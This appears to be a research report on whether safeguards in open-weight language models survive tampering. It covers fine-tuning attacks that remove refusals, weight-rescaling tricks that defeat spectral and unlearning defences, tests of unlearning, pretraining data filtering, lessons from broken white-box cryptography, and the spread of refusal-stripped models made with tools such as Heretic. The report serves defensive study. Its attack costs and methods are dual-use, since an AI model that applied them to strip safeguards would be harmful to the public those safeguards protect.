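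MimosaNet, an older design, relied on concealment from the start. Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019), in *MIMOSANET*, wanted to stop thieves from disguising a stolen network by altering its weights. They split neurons into parts with weights of very different sizes and added "deceptive" neurons whose effects cancel out until someone changes their weights. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.4 percent accuracy, random changes of 5 percent to the original weights lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. After the treatment, changes of less than 1 percent lowered accuracy to the level of guessing. Further training damaged the treated network in the same way.

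Szentannai and colleagues recognised that the method works only if the attacker can't find and remove the added neurons. A layer with 32 original neurons and 12 added ones contains 946 possible pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. They therefore proposed splitting the deceptive neurons further, so that an attacker would have to search through larger groups, whose number grows exponentially. This shows only that trying every group is slow. In their worked example, each part of a split neuron has incoming weights that are almost exact multiples of the whole neuron's, so an attacker could probably find the parts by looking for proportional weights and then add them back together.

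### Comparison with the obfuscation theorem

The limit on SpecDef and the impossibility of virtual black-box obfuscation are both negative results about published programs, but they have little else in common.

| | Obfuscation | Slowing fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Which defences fail? | Every general-purpose obfuscator | Those that enlarge singular values |
| On which programs? | Some specially built ones | Standard neural networks |
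| What does the proof assume? | Nothing unproven, for efficient obfuscators | Bounded inputs and well-behaved components |
| What does the attacker get? | Hidden information, up to the source code | An equivalent model with smaller singular values |
| At what cost? | Polynomial time | At most (k − 1) · n extra layers |

The obfuscation theorem is mathematically far more general than the result on fine-tuning, since it applies even to methods that nobody has invented yet. But it does little to help a developer predict what will happen to a particular model, which probably isn't one of the specially built programs. The fine-tuning result covers a narrow family of defences, and it describes an attack on ordinary models that use them and roughly what resources the attack requires. A developer who releases a model protected only by SpecDef should expect an informed attacker to remove the protection.

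The proof on fine-tuning shows that the attacker can shrink the singular values, but not that the enlarged model will then train well. Adding many layers can make gradients explode, which happened when Rosati and colleagues attacked the small model with every layer defended. Their evidence that training recovers comes from experiments on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Other formal results

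Some defences try to remove harmful knowledge from a model's weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no such knowledge left can still be quick to retrain. Their smallest example is a model that outputs a · x, where x is +1 or −1 and the harmful answer is x itself. When a = 0, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. But the error is ½(a − 1)², so one training step with a learning rate of 1 takes a from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right.

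Their general argument uses the fact that an attacker can rescale a model's weights without changing its outputs. Rescaling leaves the information in the model unchanged but can make training much faster. A guarantee based on information alone would therefore have to hold for the fastest-training version the attacker can reach. In one test on a small language model after unlearning, multiplying some of its attention weights by 32 and dividing others by 32 reduced relearning from 280 steps to 25.

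The same removal method can produce models that reveal equally little but behave quite differently under attack. If the output is a · b · x, a model with a = 0 and b = 1 recovers in one training step, while a model with a = 0 and b = 0 never changes, because both gradients are zero. Even the second model isn't safe, since an attacker could add a little noise to the weights and continue training. Removing knowledge may still slow an attack, but a guarantee also has to cover how the training proceeds.

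*Safety Anchor* (2026) argues against defences that block particular directions of harmful training, because a model has so many weights that an attacker can always find a direction at right angles to the blocked ones that still reduces the error on harmful examples. This fits the experimental record. In the survey *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), for example, harmfulness rose in all 72 runs that continued training a defended model.

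Positive theorems also exist, but they hold only when the attacker is restricted. The network of three voting copies described earlier can't change at all under gradient descent, but anyone can delete two copies. Rosati and colleagues have also published work on controlling curvature for particular kinds of data, with guarantees under stated assumptions about the attack. SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning too, and this work could fix that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes mathematically verifiable safety limits as promising for open-weight models, but notes that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of the largest models.

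### The price of starting again

A much simpler argument limits every safeguard, however it works. As *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out, nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train the same model from scratch. In the notation of the first section, where C is the cost of getting from the released model M to a useful, compliant version M′:

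- C(M → M′) ≤ cost of training an equivalent model without the safeguard

It therefore remains open how close to this ceiling a safeguard can get, and whether removing it would then take more resources than a likely attacker has.

Current safeguards seem to be far below it. The essay estimates that Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences with 40 billion parameters, cost about $10 million to train. If attack costs grow in proportion to model size, the 40-run search from the previous section would cost less than $5,000 on a model that large, about one two-thousandth of the training cost. Even an excellent safeguard might not close the gap, because training from scratch has to produce all of a model's knowledge, while an attacker only has to restore the part that is useful for harm.

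The ceiling is also falling. At the faster of the two rates in the previous section, which counts improvements in both algorithms and hardware, the $10 million would fall to about $32,000 in four years. With hardware improvements alone, it would fall to about $2.6 million. The faster rate is uncertain because progress in algorithms tends to come in jumps.

Larger models might be better protected if removing a safeguard from them costs more. Suppose removal costs $200 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and a developer wants it to cost at least $10,000 three years from now for a model with 700 billion. The cost would have to grow as the 1.07th power of model size if only hardware improves, and as the 1.8th power at the faster rate. The essay suggests that the cost could instead grow less than proportionally to model size, because larger models learn from fewer examples.

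The ceiling also depends on what other developers release. An attacker who wants a capable model without safeguards can start from any comparable model, so what matters is the cost of removing safeguards from the cheapest one. If a rival publishes an equally capable model whose refusals can be removed with $10 of fine-tuning, a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove protects the developer's own model but does little to keep the capability from attackers.

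## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out work better than guarding it?

Refusal is a behaviour, so a developer who wants it to last needs removal resistance. Dangerous knowledge is different. If a developer worries that the weights contain instructions for a biological weapon, the goal is that nobody who holds the weights can get the instructions out, and that is confidentiality. How well a model meets this goal depends on why it doesn't give the instructions:

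| Why the model doesn't answer | What the weights contain | What an attacker has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses | The knowledge | Examples of compliance, or a weight edit |
| Unlearning suppressed the knowledge | Usually most of the knowledge, in a form that ordinary questions don't reach | A little training on related material |
| It never learned, because the developer filtered the training data | Only what the remaining documents imply | The knowledge itself |

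Suppressed and absent knowledge are hard to tell apart, since both models simply do badly on test questions.

### Telling a hidden fact from a missing one

One common unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses training, adjusting the weights to make dangerous text less likely. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random direction and holds its other activations steady. *K-Bench* (2026) also describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations. These methods are of little use in a released model, because the user can leave the intervention out.

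Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If unlearning had fully removed this fact, the final weights would look no different in a world where the answer was 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal then means

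- I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can rerun history with a different date, so Deeb and Roger test for removal indirectly:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune it on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the other fifth.

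Learning the year of one event can't teach a model the year of another, so if the untaught answers come back, they must already have been in the weights. The test works because unlearning tends to make a model answer badly across a whole subject, and retraining on some of the facts undoes this for the rest.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, then retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. On facts learned in pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. In one test, retraining recovered most of the forgotten facts even when they had strengthened RMU, one of the three methods, until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent.

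They also ran the test on randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2 percent after training on the others, so the retraining itself revealed little about the birthdays being tested. When a model had learned the birthdays in a short round of fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods resisted retraining much better, with recovery below 35 percent. Facts that a model learns late may be easier to remove. If so, research that tests unlearning on such facts because they are convenient to control will make its methods look better than they are.

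The test can show that a fact was present but not that it was absent. If a model hid each fact separately, retraining on some might not release the others. Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed some birthdays while answering questions about others, and retraining still raised its accuracy on the concealed ones from 35 to 83 percent. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

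### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether these methods failed only because they imitated ignorance badly. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two responded almost identically. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights still held a good deal of Korean despite the close imitation.

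A model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with bilingual models that had been through ordinary unlearning. The copies resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

The definition of virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation helps explain this. Anyone who could query the teacher and read its next-word probabilities could have trained the same copy, so the copy's weights can't reveal anything about the teacher that black-box access wouldn't. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because an obfuscator has to preserve a program's function exactly and a distilled copy only approximates it. But a copy can inherit whatever the teacher still reveals in its outputs, so the first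 round of unlearning has to be good.

Training a copy from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues propose a cheaper method, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

- (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

where θ is now the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. More damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

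Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. When used to remove weapons-related knowledge from a released model with 2 billion parameters, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the average score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 percent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, using text equal to 0.015 percent of its original training data.

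### Deep Ignorance

The more direct approach is to remove the dangerous material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The final stage, covering the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialist text.

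The filter used key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. It flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in the final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged final-stage documents to a small classifier trained to separate worrying biology from ordinary biology, which reduced the share removed in that stage to 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

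A model can score 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on that test. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

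They then fine-tuned the models on documents about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't improve the filtered models' weapons-related scores, but it soon undid circuit breakers, one of the defences from the TamperBench comparison. One would expect this difference if circuit breakers suppress knowledge, while filtering keeps the model from learning it.

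The 10,000-step figure applies to one set of attack settings. At the highest learning rate in the SpecDef comparison by Rosati and colleagues, the strongly filtered model lasted only about twice as long as the best of the other earlier defences.

### What the attacker has to bring

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that even a 10,000-step run costs only about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already has suitable text.

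Getting the data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and test questions they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to produce. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and would also need expert help. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than the relatively harmless material they used as a stand-in. But nobody has measured how much of it an attack needs or how good it has to be.

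Maiwald and colleagues studied a case where the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and public databases are full of these sequences. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without any viral proteins. The largest models were clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but about as good on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost at most $79 for the largest model. By a rough calculation, it took less than half a percent of the computation used to train that model.

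Other 2026 work tries to make filtered models slower to teach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. It used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because small models show little dangerous ability. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU.

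O'Brien and colleagues had tried going beyond filtering by adding false documents about the missing subjects, but this often raised the models' scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with gradient ascent. They filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made some of the removed documents less likely. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model:

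| Method, on models with about 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The improvement is about twentyfold, and it grew with model size, but the training still takes very little computation. Training uses roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 2.09 million tokens require about 1.3 × 10^16 operations. At the processor speed assumed earlier for tamper-resistant models, that takes about half a minute.

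It isn't clear how the amount of fine-tuning needed will grow as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models.

### Why the obfuscation theorem doesn't apply

Barak and colleagues' attack works because an obfuscated program has to contain its secrets to run. A filtered model doesn't need the withheld fact for anything it does, so the developer can leave that fact out.

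Suppose the withheld fact Y is independent of all the text that remains. The weights θ come from that text and some random numbers, so I(θ; Y) = 0. Now let A be any attack on the weights. No computation can add information about Y that its input lacked, so

- I(A(θ); Y) ≤ I(θ; Y) = 0

δ is then exactly zero in the inequality that defined confidentiality in the first section. This protection is also stronger than obfuscation. An obfuscated secret is safe only while attackers lack the computing power to recover it, but no amount of computing power can recover a fact from weights that don't depend on it. The protection holds even if the attacker reads every weight and the developer publishes the filter's design.

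Filtering is meant to produce something like M₀, the model in the earlier poison example that never contained the recipe and so needs no obfuscation.

The guarantee rests on the assumption that the training data doesn't reveal the fact. If the filter misses a document, or the remaining text implies the fact, the weights may still contain it. The suppression in *DETER* deliberately weakens this assumption by training on the removed documents. A model that has learned to avoid the true answer might reveal it by rating it suspiciously low. This risk is theoretical so far, but it means the extra resistance to removal somewhat reduces confidentiality.

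The guarantee also covers only what attackers can extract from the model, not what they can teach it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed with their one-weight example that a model with no knowledge of a subject can still learn it quickly.

### Where filtering doesn't help

A user can put the missing documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and their filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. They note that someone who can find a document with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is fair for a single fact, but a capable model could still help a novice understand and combine several papers.

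Strong models may also infer what the developer left out. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Casper and colleagues leave open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that passes a filter. The guarantee above doesn't cover a method that follows from textbook chemistry, because such a method isn't independent of the textbooks. The language models in these filtering experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters and could not have done original research, so the experiments are weak evidence about models that can.

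Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. For example, attackers and defenders of computer systems need to know many of the same things. Casper and colleagues also report that filters for niche scientific topics have worked poorly and that one used for gpt-oss was ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

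Many harms need no special knowledge. A model can write abuse or agree to a harmful request using skills learned from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. To prevent such harms, developers still have to rely on behaviour such as refusal, which is difficult to make last.

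A developer can combine filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, and it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. Before that training, one of the filtered models had described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", so an attacker who fine-tuned the refusals away would presumably still get a model with poor medical knowledge.

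## How well do the breaks of white-box cryptography forecast the fate of model safeguards?

White-box cryptography is meant to hide a secret key inside a program that the attacker owns. Streaming companies use it so that subscribers can watch a film without getting its decryption key, and payment apps use it to protect credentials stored on a phone. By January 2023, attackers had broken every publicly known white-box version of a standard cipher.

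The past breaks of white-box cryptography are a good guide to what people attacking a released model can do, because both kinds of attacker are in almost the same position. They are less useful for predicting how hard the attack will be, because it requires altering a model instead of extracting a key.

### A key spread over lookup tables

AES is a widely used encryption standard. An ordinary AES program keeps its key in memory, where the computer's owner can read it. In 2002 Chow, Eisen, Johnson and van Oorschot replaced the program's calculations with lookup tables that already had the key worked into them. They also disguised each table T as

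- T′ = O ∘ T ∘ I⁻¹

where I and O are random scramblings of the table's input and output. The next table undoes O before doing anything else, so the scramblings cancel and the program still encrypts correctly. On its own, a disguised table reveals nothing about the key.

AES repeatedly combines pairs of bytes, and a table that combines two scrambled bytes takes up 65,536 bytes. To keep the program small, Chow and colleagues scrambled each half of a byte separately, which needs a table of only 256 half-byte entries. But a change in one half then no longer affected how the other half was scrambled, so they added another layer of mixing to partly compensate.

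They didn't expect the protection to last. According to Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Cryptography*, the inventors themselves conjectured that no long-term defence exists. In 2004 other cryptographers recovered the key by analysing several tables together. Later designs did no better:

| Design | Proposed | First break | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, original design | 2002 | 2004 | 2^30, later 2^22 |
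| DES (an older cipher), improved design | 2005 | 2007 | 2^14 |
| AES with added perturbations | 2006 | 2010 | 2^17 |
| AES, new design | 2009 | 2012 | 2^32 |
| AES rewritten using equivalent ciphers | 2011 | 2013 | 2^22 |

At a billion steps a second, 2^32 steps take about four seconds. Trying every possible 128-bit key would take 2^128 steps.

### Recovering a key without understanding the program

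Those attacks required knowing what each table did. Vendors kept their designs secret, so attackers first had to reverse engineer them, which took a lot of time.

In 2016 Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen published differential computation analysis (DCA), which makes most of that work unnecessary. They adapted it from a method of extracting keys from chips by measuring their power consumption. The attacker goes through these steps:

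1. Run the program on many random inputs and record its memory accesses as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Guess one byte of the key. From the guess, predict one bit of a value that the program must compute for each input.
3. Sort the recordings into two groups according to the predicted bit, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat this for all 256 possible bytes and keep the guess that gives the largest difference.

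A correct guess sorts the recordings by a value the program computed, so the groups' averages differ sharply at the moment the program handled that value, whereas a wrong guess sorts them more or less at random. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses. For one AES program with undisguised tables, 100 recordings were enough to recover the key.

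The attack also works on disguised tables, because the scrambling leaves a statistical link to the key. This link arises partly because values are scrambled half a byte at a time to limit the size of the tables. Alpirez Bock and colleagues proved that, with half-byte scrambling, the correct guess of the key produces a recognisable set of results.

Bos and Michiels, who worked at the chip maker NXP, reported that differential computation analysis (DCA) could extract the key from all publicly available white-box programs. They didn't test commercial products, because they knew of no company that had published one as a challenge. Chip designers use random numbers to defend against the hardware attack that DCA adapts, but someone who controls the computer can switch off the source of randomness.

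### Four contests

Since 2017, the WhibOx contest has invited some people to submit programs with hidden keys and others to extract the keys. Attackers eventually broke all 265 entries.

| Contest | Algorithm | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA, a digital signature scheme | 97 | At most 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Almost 5 days |

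Most entries were broken much sooner, and in 2017, 86 percent lasted less than a day. Three programs were still unbroken when the 2019 contest ended. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) demonstrated a new method by breaking all three in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*.

The attackers had little financial incentive. According to the contest page of WhibOx (2024), the top attacking team made 46 breaks and won $600. Most of its members worked for Germany's federal information security agency, and the same people came second among the designers.

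The designs in the earlier table lasted two to four years, whereas contest entries lasted days or weeks. This is probably because survival time depends heavily on how many skilled people are trying to break a design, not because the contest designers were much worse. A safeguard that nobody has broken a year after release may just not have attracted a serious attacker.

### Copying the program and leaving the key inside

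A subscriber can share a streaming service without its key by copying the whole decryption program and giving it to a friend. Cryptographers call this code lifting, and hiding the key doesn't prevent it.

Alpirez Bock, Amadori and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography*, argue that resistance to key extraction is of little use on its own. A program could hide its key perfectly and still output every message unencrypted. Even virtual black-box obfuscation wouldn't stop misuse, since a perfectly obfuscated program still runs when somebody copies it. Researchers have therefore defined several other goals:

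- One-wayness: nobody can use the encryption program to decrypt.
- Incompressibility: the program is very large and stops working if anyone shortens it, which makes it awkward to share.
- Traceability: each copy carries a mark that identifies its original owner.
- Hardware-binding: the program works only with a particular device.
- Application-binding: the program works only inside a particular application, which might ask for a password or check the input first.

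Code lifting isn't an attack on a released model, because the developer wants people to copy the model. A lifted decryption program already does everything its new owner wants, but a copied model still includes the refusals, so an attacker gains something only by altering it.

A large file size is unlikely to help either. In a set of slides, Rivain (2017) accepted that code lifting can't be avoided and gave the example of a program larger than 10 gigabytes. People already share language models of that size. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

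Application-binding is the goal most like refusal, since it requires that nobody can separate a useful function from the check that guards it. Alpirez Bock and colleagues decided not to define it formally. The check could be almost anything, and even if it is a simple password, an attacker who controls the machine could intercept a valid password and use it with a copy of the program. The long list of broken schemes concerns key extraction, so it provides little direct evidence about this goal.

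### Comparing the two problems

The last column of this table shows how each feature changes the outlook for a model safeguard from what the white-box record alone would suggest.

| Feature | White-box program | Released model | Outlook for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the file | Attacker has it | Attacker has it | As bad, or slightly worse |
| Time offline | Unlimited, but the secret may expire | Unlimited, and the abilities stay useful | Worse |
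| Recall | Vendor can change the key | Developer can't change existing copies | Worse |
| Effect of one break | Often limited to one key or service | One altered model serves everyone | Worse |
| Target | One exact key | Any useful model that complies | Worse |
| Checking success | Exact | By degrees | Worse for refusal, better for expert knowledge |
| Task | Extract information | Produce an altered program | Better |
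| What has to survive the attack | Only the key | The model's abilities | Better |
| Substitutes | Few | Other models | Worse for public safety |

People attacking a model start with a small advantage over people attacking white-box cryptography. Developers normally publish weights in formats that standard training software can open, because they want people to use them, whereas white-box vendors usually wrap their programs in further layers of obfuscation.

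White-box vendors can also force customers to install regular updates, a practice cryptographers call software aging, and hope that each version expires before anyone breaks it. Alpirez Bock and colleagues note that this makes sense only for secrets of short-term interest, such as the key to a live football broadcast. Model developers lack this remedy because a released model keeps working without updates.

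An attacker trying to remove a behaviour has two advantages over one trying to recover a key. The first is feedback. A 128-bit key with one wrong bit is useless, so an attacker who could only test whole keys would never know when they were close. DCA succeeded because it let attackers test one byte at a time. Fine-tuning provides this kind of feedback from the start, since the gradient shows which small changes make a refusal less likely. The second is that a huge number of different weight settings produce a compliant and useful model, whereas only one key is correct.

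A model safeguard can also help the defender when it only partly works. If it leaves the model's answers unreliable, an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon may need an expert to check them. By contrast, anyone can verify a white-box program's key by encrypting a known message, and the program has nothing left to protect once the key is out.

The attacker's need to preserve the model's abilities ought to be the safeguard's main advantage. Someone who extracts an AES key can discard the protected program and use an ordinary one, but someone who wants a model's help has to keep the weights that provide it. Hossain and colleagues have evidence that this limits attackers. When they let attackers sacrifice 20 percent of a model's general-knowledge score instead of 10 percent, harmfulness rose further, especially in two of the smaller Qwen models. When that score fell by at least 10 percent,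 scores for instruction following, conversation, maths and coding usually did too. But even the 10 percent limit didn't protect any of the 21 models they tested.

Finally, someone who wants to decrypt a particular film needs that film's key, whereas someone whose request a model refuses can try another model. Any one safeguard may therefore attract fewer attacks, but it also benefits the public less.

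### How altered models spread

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined how people share models deliberately altered to remove their refusals. It found 3,471 such models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 per original. The copies were mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers.

Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies, while 61 percent of the people who altered models published only one. One of the three accounts, which had made 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. 10a Labs reports that further copies persist elsewhere, so removing an original or even a major distributor doesn't remove all copies of the model.

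A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, lets people remove a model's refusals with a single command. In the 22 months before its release, people published about 89 original altered models a month. In the following four and a half months, they published about 338 a month. Heretic accounted for a little over half of these, but other methods still produced about 150 a month, up from 89, so Heretic can't account for the whole increase. Its role is still similar to that of DCA, because in both cases one group automated an expert's job so that other people could do it.

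10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended altered models, and classed 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious. These figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the search results and nobody measured its error rate. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, as a service that makes models easy to install became more popular. Making altered models harder to find and install might therefore reduce misuse more than making refusals somewhat harder to remove.

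*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, averaging 15,461 downloads each. The total is about 179 million downloads, though one person can download a model many times. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 percent of these models as breaking its content policy.

### What each side makes of the record

Pessimists can point out that model safeguards already seem to be following the pattern of white-box cryptography, whose designs looked secure until someone other than the designer examined them. Casper and colleagues observe that when outsiders test tamper-resistant safeguards, even the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, regardless of what their designers reported.

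An optimist could reply that white-box designers had an unusually hard task, because they had to reproduce a standard cipher exactly, including the structure that attackers knew how to exploit. Cryptographers who were free to design new ciphers for incompressibility have produced many that remain unbroken. Model developers have a similar freedom because they can change what a model learns. Casper and colleagues, though pessimistic about whether safeguards can withstand attempts to undo them, consider data filtering one of the more promising approaches for whole fields of science.

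But the comparison with incompressible ciphers is imperfect, because their designers succeeded partly by settling for a more modest goal than that of filtering, which leaves the secret out altogether. The ciphers' large tables work as a substitute key, so an attacker who copies all of them can do whatever the key's owner can.

Binding programs to hardware may also help. In their 2020 paper, Alpirez Bock and colleagues constructed an encryption scheme that is secure in ordinary use but whose key an attacker can extract from any white-box version. The same scheme can be secure if the program is bound to a device. They expected hardware-bound programs to be more robust and suggested that a contest for them might produce designs that last more than eight weeks. The 2021 and 2024 contests still tested key extraction, so they provide no evidence on whether hardware binding helps.

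Casper and colleagues doubt that this would help released models much. Locking a model to secure hardware requires specialised equipment that many developers can't afford, and they expect it to be useful only in niche applications. Developers could instead publish an encrypted model that runs only with their help on each input, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

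They see more promise in releasing models in stages. A developer can give a limited group access, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. The developer could also hold something like a WhibOx contest then, when a failure could still change the decision to release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing with fine-tuning attacks before release.

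### Is delay enough?

Many people who work on white-box cryptography don't expect their designs to stay secure forever. *Hiding your white box designs is not enough*, a set of slides about DCA, advises designers to forget about perfect security. A design succeeds if an attack costs more than the attacker would gain. The slides add that DCA made this standard harder to meet because the attack is cheap.

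That standard works less well when attackers share their results. Suppose a developer raised the cost of removing refusals to $10,000, far above the estimates for today's safeguards. If one person paid this and published a model that received the average number of downloads reported in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the cost would be about 65 cents per download. The attack would be worthwhile for users as a group even if each user gained only a little.

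But somebody has to pay the $10,000 first. Most people who publish altered models have published only one, and many might give up if altering a model took more than a few dollars and an evening. A higher cost would then reduce the variety of altered models and delay their release. It would do much less to stop a criminal group or a government, which could pay the full amount and keep the altered model to itself.

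How much a delay is worth also depends on other developers. Let d be the time a safeguard lasts after release, and let r be the time until somebody publishes an equally capable model without an effective safeguard. The safeguard keeps the capability from attackers for at most

- min(d, r)

If it lasts a year but a rival releases a comparable unprotected model after two months, the public gains two months.

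Open models trail closed ones by about four months according to Mozilla's 2026 report, and by 6 to 12 months according to earlier work cited by Casper and colleagues. With a four-month gap, a safeguard that lasted 51 days, like the best WhibOx entries, would extend the wait by about 40 percent, provided no unprotected equivalent appeared in the meantime. One that lasted two days would extend it by less than 2 percent. Current safeguards for models with 8 billion parameters probably last closer to two days, since the 40-run search described earlier would take about 25 hours on one graphics processor.

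Even a delay of several weeks helps only if someone uses it to prepare defences. Software companies could use the time to find and fix flaws in their products with the help of stronger closed models, so an attacker with a newly altered open model would find fewer targets. Defences against a biological weapon usually take much longer than several weeks to prepare.
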